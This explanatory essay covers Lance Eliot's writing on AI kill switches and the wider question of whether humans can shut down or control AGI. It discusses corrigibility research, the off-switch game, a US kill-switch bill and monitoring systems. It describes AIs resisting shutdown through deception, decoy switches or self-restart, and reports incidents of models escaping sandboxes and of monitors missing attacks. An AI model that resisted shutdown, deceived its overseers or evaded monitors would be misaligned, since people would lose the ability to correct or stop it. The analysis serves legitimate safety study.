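# Lance Eliot on whether humans can switch off or stay in charge of AGI

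## Who Lance Eliot is and what the question asks

Lance Eliot is a consultant and columnist on artificial intelligence (AI), best known for a Forbes column he was writing by 2019. His subjects include self-driving cars, AI in legal practice, kill switches (ways to stop an AI system while it is running) and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The last two raise the question of whether people could switch off an AGI, if someone built one, or keep control of it in some other way.

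That question used to come up mostly in science fiction and a small research field, but now it concerns the wider public too. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", and half said development should pause. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill on AI kill switches.

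### Eliot's career and writings

Eliot's career details come from author profiles that he presumably wrote or supplied. According to his National Law Review profile, he advises law firms about AI through his company, Techbrium Inc., and was previously a technology executive, a venture capitalist, a partner in a consulting firm and a professor at the University of Southern California, where he headed an AI lab. Thinkers360, a directory of business commentators and speakers, lists him as Techbrium's founder and chief executive. His New Law Journal profile gives his title as Chief AI Scientist and also lists a fellowship at CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics. The National Law Review profile, copyrighted 2025, describes the Stanford fellowship in the past tense, so it has probably ended.

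The profiles also give readership figures, with no outside source. The National Law Review profile lists more than 8.1 million views for the Forbes column. The profile on the bookseller AbeBooks lists more than 7.4 million for the column and his other writings combined. The smaller figure covers more writing, so it is presumably older.

Eliot writes a great deal. Thinkers360 lists 25 Forbes columns dated between 24 March and 15 June 2022, or one every three or four days. In August 2026 he was still posting a short monthly podcast episode about self-driving cars, each with a pointer to his Forbes column (Eliot, 2026). He also wrote for AI Trends, an online publication about the AI industry, under the byline "the AI Trends Insider". AbeBooks lists 71 titles under his name. Some of this material is reused. According to a bookseller's blurb, one of his books on self-driving cars is based on the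 Insider series and his podcasts. The four books he cites in a 2020 paper were all published by LBE Press, and LBE are his initials.

In *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, the most formal of his writings considered here, Eliot (2020) adapts the car industry's scale of driving automation to the work of lawyers. His version has seven levels. Level 0 is paper and manual work. At Level 4 a system reasons on its own within one area of law, and at Level 5 it does so across all of them. Level 6 is "superhuman" legal reasoning. In 2020 he judged that no system had reached Level 4 or 5. He called Level 6 a placeholder for something that might never occur, and said the framework is neutral on whether superhuman AI is coming. *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence (AAI)*, a December 2020 paper on antitrust law, uses the same seven levels.

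This account of Eliot's views rests on three of his texts, the legal-reasoning paper and two AI Trends columns from early 2021 that survive as reposts. *Red Kill Switch for AI Autonomous Systems* (2021) is about whether a stop button would help the passengers of a self-driving car, and *Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and AI* (2021) is about when such a car should obey an order. His Forbes columns on AGI were not available, so this account does not describe or guess at their arguments. That gap matters because all three texts are older than ChatGPT, both columns are mainly about cars, and Eliot, who has published at that rate for years, may well have changed his mind.

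### Four terms

AGI is usually defined, for instance in Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), as AI that does at least as well as a person at virtually any cognitive task and can apply what it has learned in one area to another. Narrow AI serves limited purposes, and Glenn (2025), in *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives diagnosing illness and driving a car as examples. An AGI could do both, and could also work out how the data centre that runs it is wired, which is part of why people worry about whether they could switch one off. Artificial superintelligence would be far better than the best people in every domain, so an argument that people could stop an AGI does not automatically apply to it.

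In his kill switch column, Eliot writes about AI becoming "sentient". Sentience is the capacity to feel or experience anything. It differs from AGI, which is defined by what a system can do, and in principle a system could have either without the other.

A kill switch, or off-switch, is any means by which people can stop a running AI system. Eliot's examples include red buttons, knobs, levers and pulling the power plug. Current versions are mostly software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one example, Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, a Salesforce business. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on its own) or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to act.

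Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting. Eliot describes it as "an intrinsic capability for permitting corrective intervention", which is slightly weaker because a system can have a capability and not use it. His Asimov column illustrates the idea without using the word. In his example, a person tells a self-driving car near the end of its useful life to drive itself to the junk heap, and a corrigible car would do so. Eliot also imagines a car that finds a way to satisfy its rules about harm and obedience while still trying to continue existing. That car would not be corrigible, even if it usually seemed obedient.

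Human authority means people keep the final say over what an AI system does, including whether it runs. The usual example is military. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* describes the conventional view that a lethal system needs a "human in the loop", an officer or civilian who pushes the button.

Eliot's 2020 paper reproduces a ten-level scale of how decisions are divided between people and computers, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. At level one the computer offers no help, and at level ten it decides everything and ignores the human. The difference between levels five and six matters most for the present question. At level five the computer needs a person's approval to carry out its suggestion, while at level six it goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. If the person doesn't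 respond, the action goes ahead only at level six, so two systems that both have "a human in the loop" can give that human very different amounts of control.

Human authority also doesn't mean that a machine obeys whoever is talking to it. Eliot says a self-driving car should refuse a passenger's order to drive onto an empty sidewalk, even though it would hurt nobody. The more natural reading of this is that the people who wrote the traffic laws and designed the car have already decided the matter and outrank the passenger, though one can also read it as a failure of human control.

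### Three questions in one

"Could people switch off an AGI?" combines three questions. The first is whether a switch can physically stop the system, which is a matter of engineering. The second is whether the system would let people use the switch, which depends on how it behaves. Theorists study this behavior under the name corrigibility, and have modeled it with the off-switch game, a mathematical model of when a machine gains by letting a person switch it off. The third is who may decide to use the switch, which depends on law, politics and the internal rules of AI companies.

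The bill in Congress shows that answering yes to one question can leave another unanswered. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), sets out two main provisions. Developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the head of national intelligence, could order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

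If Congress passed the bill and every developer complied, there would be a switch and an official with the legal power to order its use, but neither would make the system comply. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the department could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. It would be odd to count on a system that is already doing something its developer did not want to comply with a shutdown order.

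Even if a system is perfectly corrigible, meaning it stops when told to, somebody still has to decide who may tell it. If it stops for anyone who asks, then a competitor or a saboteur can stop it too, which would be a serious flaw in a system that ran part of a hospital or a power grid. Klaassen and Frazier think this question is badly neglected. In their view, lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified.

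Even as an engineering problem, shutting down AI is harder than pressing a button. Companies can turn off individual servers, but Axios points out that very capable systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, and that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system built to evade them. President Trump, by contrast, has said that people will always have something to stop robots: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." MuleSoft claims that its product's kill order holds even if the agent tries to get around it. That may be true of an agent that depends on credentials its owner controls, but the order would not obviously stop one that had obtained access somewhere else.

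A more ambitious proposal is to build the switch into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license", so that withholding the license would cut off the computing power a system needs. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. To work everywhere, the technology would also have to be in every cutting-edge chip, so the governments of countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate on installing it.

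A further difficulty for all three questions is that people have to notice that they need the switch. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, along with four other services. OpenAI was able to pause some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but it did so only after the break-ins. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Under the new procedure, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because hesitation now leads to a stop, but it offers no protection if the monitor fails to raise the alarm.

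The forum post *Can't we just unplug it?* argues that people may know full well how powerful a system is and still see no reason to turn it off until it is too late. Companies have begun to measure how often a monitor would miss such a reason. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. Twenty of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. Anthropic has since patched some of them. Because Anthropic designed the 40 attacks for the test, the miss rate for a real system acting on its own could be lower, or higher if that system were better at hiding than the people who wrote the test.

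## What Eliot argues about kill switches

In his January 2021 column on kill switches, Eliot says he thinks people are wrong to put their faith in a red button when a complex AI system is in the middle of a task. Pressing the button might not stop the AI, and if it did, the sudden stop could itself do harm. He opens with the common expectation that hitting the button ends the trouble when a machine goes haywire, and with films in which the hero has to get past the AI to reach it. He makes his argument briefly for AI in general and at much greater length for self-driving cars.

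### Why the button might not work

An AI system often directs many smaller systems. If someone shuts off the main AI, the smaller systems may keep running without guidance. One of them might even switch the AI back on, because it isn't programmed to recognize that a person meant the AI to stop. The restart could take a fraction of a second, so the person might never notice that the kill switch had worked.

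Companies routinely run programs that restart other programs after a crash, and these may not distinguish a crash from a deliberate shutdown. Eliot doesn't suggest a remedy. The obvious one is to have the stop command also disable the restarting programs, but that works only if the engineers know about all of them.

Eliot then supposes that the AI "does not want to be stopped", like HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Such an AI might direct the person to a decoy switch that does nothing. It might also warn that the smaller systems would go haywire without it. The warning is harder to deal with than the decoy because, by Eliot's account of those systems, it could be true, so an operator who ignored everything the AI said would sometimes ignore good information.

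Eliot says some developers want to give AI built-in incentives to let people switch it off. He objects that an AI which gains from a shutdown might seek one when nothing is wrong, and might invent a danger to get someone to press the button.

Eliot presents most of this as a problem for a future sentient AI, and he thought the AI of 2021 was nowhere near sentience. But he warns that ordinary AI could behave in the same ways if its programmers built the behavior in, on purpose or by mistake. He gives no real example, but the point is sound and matters for AGI, because even a system without feelings could resist a shutdown if it had a goal that the shutdown would get in the way of.

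### Cutting the car's network connection

The rest of the column is about cars in which the AI does all the driving. People who want a red button in such cars want it either to cut the car's network connections or to stop the AI.

Cutting the network is less controversial, since the car should be able to drive without a connection. The usual reason for doing it is to stop a computer virus that attacks through the network, but Eliot doubts that it would help much. By the time a passenger notices anything, the virus may already be in the car, and without a connection the fleet operator can't send a fix. A passenger in a swerving car also can't easily tell whether the network or the AI is at fault. Eliot worries that passengers would press the button, assume they had solved the problem and put off more useful measures, though he doesn't say what those would be in a car without controls.

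He also asks who would turn the connection back on. If it came back automatically after a moment, the attack would resume. If only the dealer or fleet operator could restore it, someone would have to get the car to them, because they couldn't reach it remotely. Passengers could have a green button to restore it themselves, but they would have no good way to tell when it was safe to press, and Eliot imagines them pressing red and green alternately.

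### Stopping the AI at 65 miles per hour

The more controversial use of a kill switch is to stop the AI itself. Eliot imagines a car doing 65 miles per hour on a freeway when a passenger decides that the AI is in trouble and hits the button. If the AI disengages at once, the car becomes an "unguided missile", because nobody is driving and the passengers probably have no steering wheel or pedals to take over with.

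Eliot gives the speed, but the other numbers and the calculation here are illustrative. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 95 feet a second. Say the car is 6 feet wide and centered in a 12-foot lane, with 3 feet on each side, and the road curves gently with a radius of 3,000 feet. If the wheels straighten when the AI cuts out, then after *d* feet the car is about *d*²/(2 × 3,000) feet from the middle of its lane. It reaches the edge of the lane after about 134 feet, or 1.4 seconds.

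On a straight road there is more time, and the outcome depends on what takes over from the AI. The table assumes the car loses 1 mile per hour each second when coasting, 15 when braking hard and 5 when pulling over.

| After the passenger presses the button | Time to stop | Distance | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing steers or brakes, and the car coasts | 65 seconds | 0.6 miles | It leaves its lane |
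| A separate system holds the lane and brakes hard | 4 seconds | 200 feet | It stands still in fast traffic |
| The AI drives on for a minute, then pulls over | 73 seconds | 1.2 miles | A faulty AI is still driving |

Eliot considers letting the AI drive just long enough to park safely, which he thinks could take from a few seconds to several minutes. He objects that the passenger pressed the button because the AI seemed faulty, and now has to trust it with a difficult maneuver. He makes the same objection to a button that only signals the AI to stop as fast as it can, and to a spoken command. He does not object to a stop button for a medical emergency, when the AI is working normally.

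This objection matters more for some faults than for others. An AI that misreads one kind of road sign may still park well, but one that a virus has taken over may not.

Another option is a separate component whose only job is to stop the car. Eliot replies that this component could also be corrupted, or could do worse than the main AI once someone activates it. He dismisses the idea too quickly. If the component failed on one press in 100, regardless of what was wrong with the main AI, it would still stop the car on the other 99. The main risk is a single cause, such as a virus, that disables both at once. Engineers can reduce that risk by keeping the component simple and off the network. Braking in a lane is also much easier to test than driving across a city.

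Even a backup that never failed could stop the car in the wrong place. *What Autonomous Cars Can Teach Us About AI Security Risk* describes a Cruise robotaxi that braked hard halfway through a turn and stopped in the middle of an intersection after wrongly predicting that an oncoming Prius would turn. The Prius hit it, and people in both cars were injured. The crash supports Eliot's point that an abrupt stop can be dangerous, though it doesn't test a kill switch, because nobody had pressed one. Self-driving systems sometimes brake suddenly for just a shadow, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*.

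### Who would press it

Passengers can't tell from a button marked "STOP" whether it cuts the network, shuts off the AI or signals the car to pull over. The car could play a briefing before each trip, as airlines do before a flight, but Eliot expects that passengers would find this tiresome and forget it in a panic. Others would press the button when nothing was wrong. He mentions a teenager fooling around, a toddler who takes it for a toy and someone who brushes against it with a shopping bag.

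Eliot thinks mainly of people inside the car, but sometimes people outside have the best reason to stop it. Cruise cars have driven through active firefighting scenes and over downed power lines, where a firefighter would have known much better than a passenger that the car had to stop. But if firefighters could reach a control from the street, a prankster or a thief could too, and might misuse it.

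Most of these difficulties arise because an untrained person has to diagnose a machine in a few seconds. Eliot's earlier book, *AI Guardian Angel Bots for Deep AI Trustworthiness* (2016), offers a partial answer. According to the publisher's description, he proposes bots that monitor an AI system, and potentially guide it, on behalf of the person who depends on it. Such a bot could notice trouble sooner than a passenger could, but it is also AI and might fail, so his doubts about a backup component apply to it as well.

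Eliot ends the column without deciding whether cars should have a red button. He asks whether people could freely shut off a sentient AI if it had something like human rights, and says the question isn't pressing yet. He then advises passengers to find out what any button or lever does before they need it.

### How far the argument carries to AGI

Eliot doesn't apply the freeway example to AGI. The danger of switching off an AI in that example comes from the job it is doing and has little to do with how intelligent it is. A car's AI is narrow, yet cutting it off at speed could kill people. An AGI working on mathematics in a data center could stop abruptly and lose only some work, but stopping one that was balancing a power grid could do great harm unless people or simpler machines were ready to take over. The example is therefore a good argument for keeping a fallback wherever an AGI does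 something people depend on, but a much weaker argument against having a switch.

The trade-off can be written as a rough formula, which is not Eliot's. Let *p* be the chance that the AI has gone wrong, *L* the harm it would then do if it carried on, *s* the chance that the switch works and *C* the harm that pressing it causes. Pressing is worthwhile when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. In a car where *C* is 10, *L* is 100 and the switch always works, the passenger should press it if the chance of a fault is above 10%. For an AGI, suppose *C* is 1,000, because it runs important services, *L* is a million and the switch works only half the time. The threshold falls to 0.2%. These numbers are made up, but *L* could be enormous. Axios reports that several Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that AI acting outside human control could destroy humanity. If they are right, pressing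 the switch could be worthwhile on slight suspicion, even if stopping the AI did great harm.

That reasoning assumes that the operator can estimate the four quantities accurately, but an AI that resisted shutdown could distort them. Eliot's lying AI exaggerates *C* when it warns of haywire subsystems, and its decoy switch makes *s* look high when it is zero. The brief first part of the column, on restarts and deception, is therefore more relevant to AGI than the long part about cars. The freeway example involves a cooperative AI, or at worst a broken one, so it doesn't show whether an AGI would let people stop it.

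Humans could also throttle a system instead of stopping it completely, as the bill before Congress would allow. This could lower *C* by leaving essential functions running, but it would also give a hostile system more time.

### What he has written about AGI

Eliot (2020) takes up AGI more directly in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*, a paper about the future of law. It reviews the debate about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI equals or surpasses human intelligence. Some people reserve the word for superintelligence, or for an "intelligence explosion" in which AI builds ever more capable AI. Eliot accepts a looser definition that AGI alone would satisfy, because people could copy a human-level AI and share it around the world, so it could do good or harm on a similar scale to a superintelligence. He doesn't connect this with kill switches, but copying would make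 them harder to use. Someone trying to stop a widely copied AGI would have to find every copy, while a passenger has only one car to stop.

In the same paper, Eliot is skeptical of some doomsday stories, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's tale of an AI that people ask to make paperclips. The AI takes over all the Earth's production capacity to do so and, in some versions, kills the humans who get in its way. Eliot cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's "Singularity Paradox", the puzzle that people fear superintelligent machines for being too dumb to have common sense. He asks why a superintelligence would be so dimwitted, and concludes that readers should be skeptical of such scenarios.

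This is not a good reason to expect an AGI to accept shutdown. An AI could understand that nobody wanted so many paperclips and keep making them because making paperclips was its goal. In a column five months later, Eliot describes an AI that lies to its operator and points to a fake switch. Such deception takes plenty of common sense, and Eliot doesn't reconcile the example with the paradox.

Eliot takes no side on whether people would stay in charge. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who notes that people might decide a singularity would be bad and prevent the research that could lead to it. People would then be exercising their authority before there was anything to switch off. In *An Impact Model of AI on the Principles of Justice*, a paper from the same month, Eliot (2020) says that AI could strengthen or undermine justice, and that the people who build and adopt it have to watch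 which way it is going.

The first paper's title refers to the legal singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI has removed all uncertainty from the law. Eliot asks 12 questions about it, including whether people or AI would then control the legal system. To illustrate his method, he imagines a study that assumes people stay in control of the law even though they can no longer understand it, but he doesn't explain how they would do so. They would be in much the same position as his passenger, who has a button but no way of knowing when to press it.

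## Would AGI accept shutdown, and who would decide?

Some people think engineers can build a switch that works whatever an AGI does. Others think a capable system with goals would have reason to stop people from using one, and some critics think a switch required by law would be dangerous. Eliot doesn't commit to any of these views in his three texts. He also worries about an AI that seeks its own shutdown, a problem mathematicians had already formalized.

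### Building a switch that works

OpenAI already runs the kind of system the engineers have in mind. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. Once someone decides to stop a job, the output ends within 35 seconds. The system is one of several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, also lists sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) for research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse after release.

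The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the halt works. A model can't produce anything unless a server runs it, and the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses it if a monitor has marked it as stopped. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check, and OpenAI wants to remove it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all the jobs it covers until it works again. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, while the public products have separate arrangements.

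This design partly solves the problem that there is no single plug to pull, because the number of servers matters little if each one checks for permission. A model would also gain nothing by disabling the switch, because doing so would stop the model.

But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes an incident on 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, in which an agent reached the public internet from a training sandbox. Monitoring raised an alarm about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and a staff member acknowledged the alarm within another three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alarm. A 35-second halt would have saved nearly all of that time if staff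 had decided immediately to stop the run, but very little if they spent most of it deciding.

Control Room also can't stop a copy running on computers that don't check with it. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that a company may not control all the data centers that run its models. The proposed chips that need an operating license would solve this problem by building the check into the hardware. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes building highly superhuman AI, considers this "entirely feasible". In the institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), he compares it to the hardware security that lets people shut down an iPhone remotely, and says the institute has built a prototype.

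The prototype makes the idea more credible but doesn't show whether such a chip would withstand a system that is very good at finding security flaws. Aguirre points out that Mythos, an Anthropic model, found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. He concludes that people can't rely on software safeguards alone, which is reasonable, but chips can have flaws too. Chips already in use without the lock would also keep running.

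### Why a capable system might resist

The usual argument that an AI would resist shutdown comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a machine's only goal is to fetch coffee. It fails if someone switches it off before it finishes, so a machine intelligent enough to see this has a reason to disable the switch. Nearly any other goal would give it the same reason.

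In *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, Aguirre applies this reasoning to AGI. He expects any highly competent agent with goals to seek power and resources and to keep itself running, perhaps by lying or making copies of itself. He also warns that AI might one day be as hard to turn off as the internet, even if it never resisted, because too much depended on it. He wants switches in hardware largely because he doesn't expect a system to cooperate.

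Russell's argument is strongest for a machine that pursues one fixed goal that gives shutdown no value. Current language models don't fit that description well. In the 2026 conference paper *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Vincent Conitzer notes that a model's output depends on its training and any higher-level instructions as well as on a goal in its prompt. A model might therefore pursue its goal less single-mindedly than the coffee machine, but it might also not follow an instruction to shut down.

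Aguirre says that even today's systems consistently try to avoid shutdown "in the right circumstances", but he cites no test. Without knowing what the systems were told and how often they resisted, readers can't tell whether this tendency is common or appears only in contrived situations. Conitzer cites a clearer but much narrower result, in which researchers trained game-playing agents to seek new experiences. The agents learned to avoid dying, even though death only sent them back to the start of the game, because the start had become too familiar to be rewarding. They had no information about off-switches, so the result supports the idea that avoiding shutdown can follow from pursuing another goal, but it doesn't show what an AGI would do.

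### Taking away the reason to resist

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask whether designers could give a system goals that leave it no reason to resist. In their model an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. They want it to meet five requirements:

- It shuts down if the programmers press the button.
- It doesn't try to prevent them from pressing it.
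- It doesn't press the button itself or try to get them to press it.
- Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it does its normal work as well as it can.

An obvious approach is to give the agent one score for its normal work and another for shutting down when the programmers press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent may manipulate its programmers if the shutdown score is too low or too high.

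For example, suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can deceive them to cut that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either deception reduces the value of its work to 9.

If shutting down is worth 5, leaving the programmers alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. Discouraging them from pressing is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6, so the agent discourages them. If shutting down is worth 15, leaving them alone is worth 12.5 and getting them to press is worth 14.4, so the agent tries to get them to press. If shutting down is worth 10, leaving them alone is worth 10 and either deception is worth less, so the agent leaves them alone.

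Eliot's objection to rewarding an AI for being shut down essentially concerns the case where the score is too high. Soares and colleagues made the same point six years earlier, and warned that such an agent might deliberately do harm so that someone would shut it down.

Their remedy in the simple model is to set the shutdown score equal to the most the agent could get from normal work, so that it is indifferent to the button. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working, and they want a corrigible system to repair a broken button or at least report it. They also reject adding penalties for deception, because the agent would then have a reason to look for forms of manipulation that the penalties didn't cover.

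*Corrigibility* (2015) called the problem of designing an AI that accepts shutdown "wide-open". *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) judged that researchers had made little progress on goals that are both useful and corrigible. Nayebi (2026) still starts from the five requirements set out in the 2015 paper.

#### Agents that learn from interruptions

A system might also learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the average reward for an outdoor trip is therefore 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside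 even though its owner would rather it carried boxes.

Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behavior rather than a feature of the world. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. One common learning method, Q-learning, already has this property under certain conditions. It calculates each action's value as if the agent will make the best available choice next, even if someone forces it to do something else. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions distort what it learns, but a small change to the method fixes this.

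Orseau and Armstrong also prove that even an ideal learning agent could be safely interruptible in a world that follows fixed, computable rules. This is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. But they assume that the designers gave the agent the right rewards, and the Q-learning result requires an environment in which the agent can always return to an earlier state, which an AGI couldn't do after an irreversible mistake.

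They also point out that the agent should accept interruptions only in the ways its designers specify, such as a digitally signed message. That would keep strangers from stopping it, but it would give whoever held the signing key a great deal of power.

#### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, describes a robot that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

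Suppose, for illustration, that the robot estimates a 0.6 chance that an action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance that it is worth -10.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person blocks the action when it is bad.

The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. If the person makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 - *e*) × 10 - 0.4 × *e* × 10, or 6 - 10*e*. Deferring is then better than acting only if *e* is below 0.4.

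With these payoffs, at any level of confidence, deferring beats acting when the person is wrong less often than the robot expects its own action to be wrong.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring beats acting if the person's error rate is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
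| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never |

A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge, and loses by deferring to a person who might be wrong. This is a serious problem for AGI, because a system that was usually right, and knew it, would have less and less reason to listen to people who were sometimes wrong. An overconfident system would behave the same way even when it was wrong.

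*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot facing a fully rational person never disables the switch. If the person is less than fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty may not be enough. In the 60% example above, the robot is quite uncertain, yet it would still overrule a person who decided by flipping a coin.

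The robot's uncertainty also has to be about what the person wants. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI whose goal is to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and have reason to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this by assuming that the robot's goal is whatever the person wants, but ensuring this is a large part of what designers don't yet know how to do.

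#### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer suggests giving an AI the primary goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The AI would sit in a deliberately weak sandbox inside a much stronger one, with the off-switch between the two. A weak AI couldn't reach the switch, so it would do the work. An AI with dangerous abilities could escape the inner sandbox and would immediately switch itself off.

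Conitzer shows that this would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold. The designers must anticipate every dangerous ability and make sure that a weaker ability is enough to reach the switch. Progress must be gradual enough for them to test a system at that intermediate level first. That system must press the switch right away, and people must then stop building stronger systems.

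Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong", and the last one looks especially doubtful. A company whose expensive new model kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer also worries that people might come to depend on a system that one day reaches the switch and shuts itself off. The plan deliberately creates the desire for shutdown that Soares and colleagues warned about, so it is safe only if pressing the button is always easier for the AI than doing harm. Still, designers could combine the plan with other safeguards, and it doesn't depend on people noticing in time that a system has become dangerous.

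### Who would hold the switch

Under the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsor's copy dated 13 July, the government could order a shutdown but would depend on the company to carry it out. The rules would apply to companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million.

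The Homeland Security secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had happened. An incident would count if the AI interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction, hid an action from a monitor or pursued a goal its developer didn't intend, even if nobody was hurt. Unintended behavior that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million in damage would also count. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order.

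A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, and the attorney general could also take it to court. The maximum fine would be heavy for a company near the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would make more than the maximum fine each day it kept the system running.

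TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cite OpenAI's testing incident as evidence that voluntary commitments aren't enough, yet the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. The secretary might therefore have no power to order a shutdown if an AGI first got out of control inside the company that built it.

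Congress officially lists the bill as H.R. 9917. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

#### The case against a mandatory switch

The headline of the Washington Examiner column *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) puts the opposing view strongly. The column opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked its controllers out of its servers, then says that "good science fiction makes for bad policy".

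The bill itself supports a serious case for the headline. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one model, a single shutdown order could disrupt them all at once. The secretary could be wrong or act for political reasons, and the harm might be done before a court heard the case. Someone who forged an order or broke into the company's shutdown system could do the same damage deliberately.

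The bill deals with some of this. An order must be proportionate to the incident, and the company must preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) so it could restart the system after a mistaken shutdown. The secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, and those rules could include moving services to a backup. But the bill doesn't explicitly repeat the duty to consider that risk for emergency orders, when it would matter most.

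Companies such as OpenAI are building shutdown systems with or without this bill, which weakens the objection that someone could hijack the switch. The objection is stronger against licensed chips, because whoever controlled the licenses might be able to stop many companies' systems at once.

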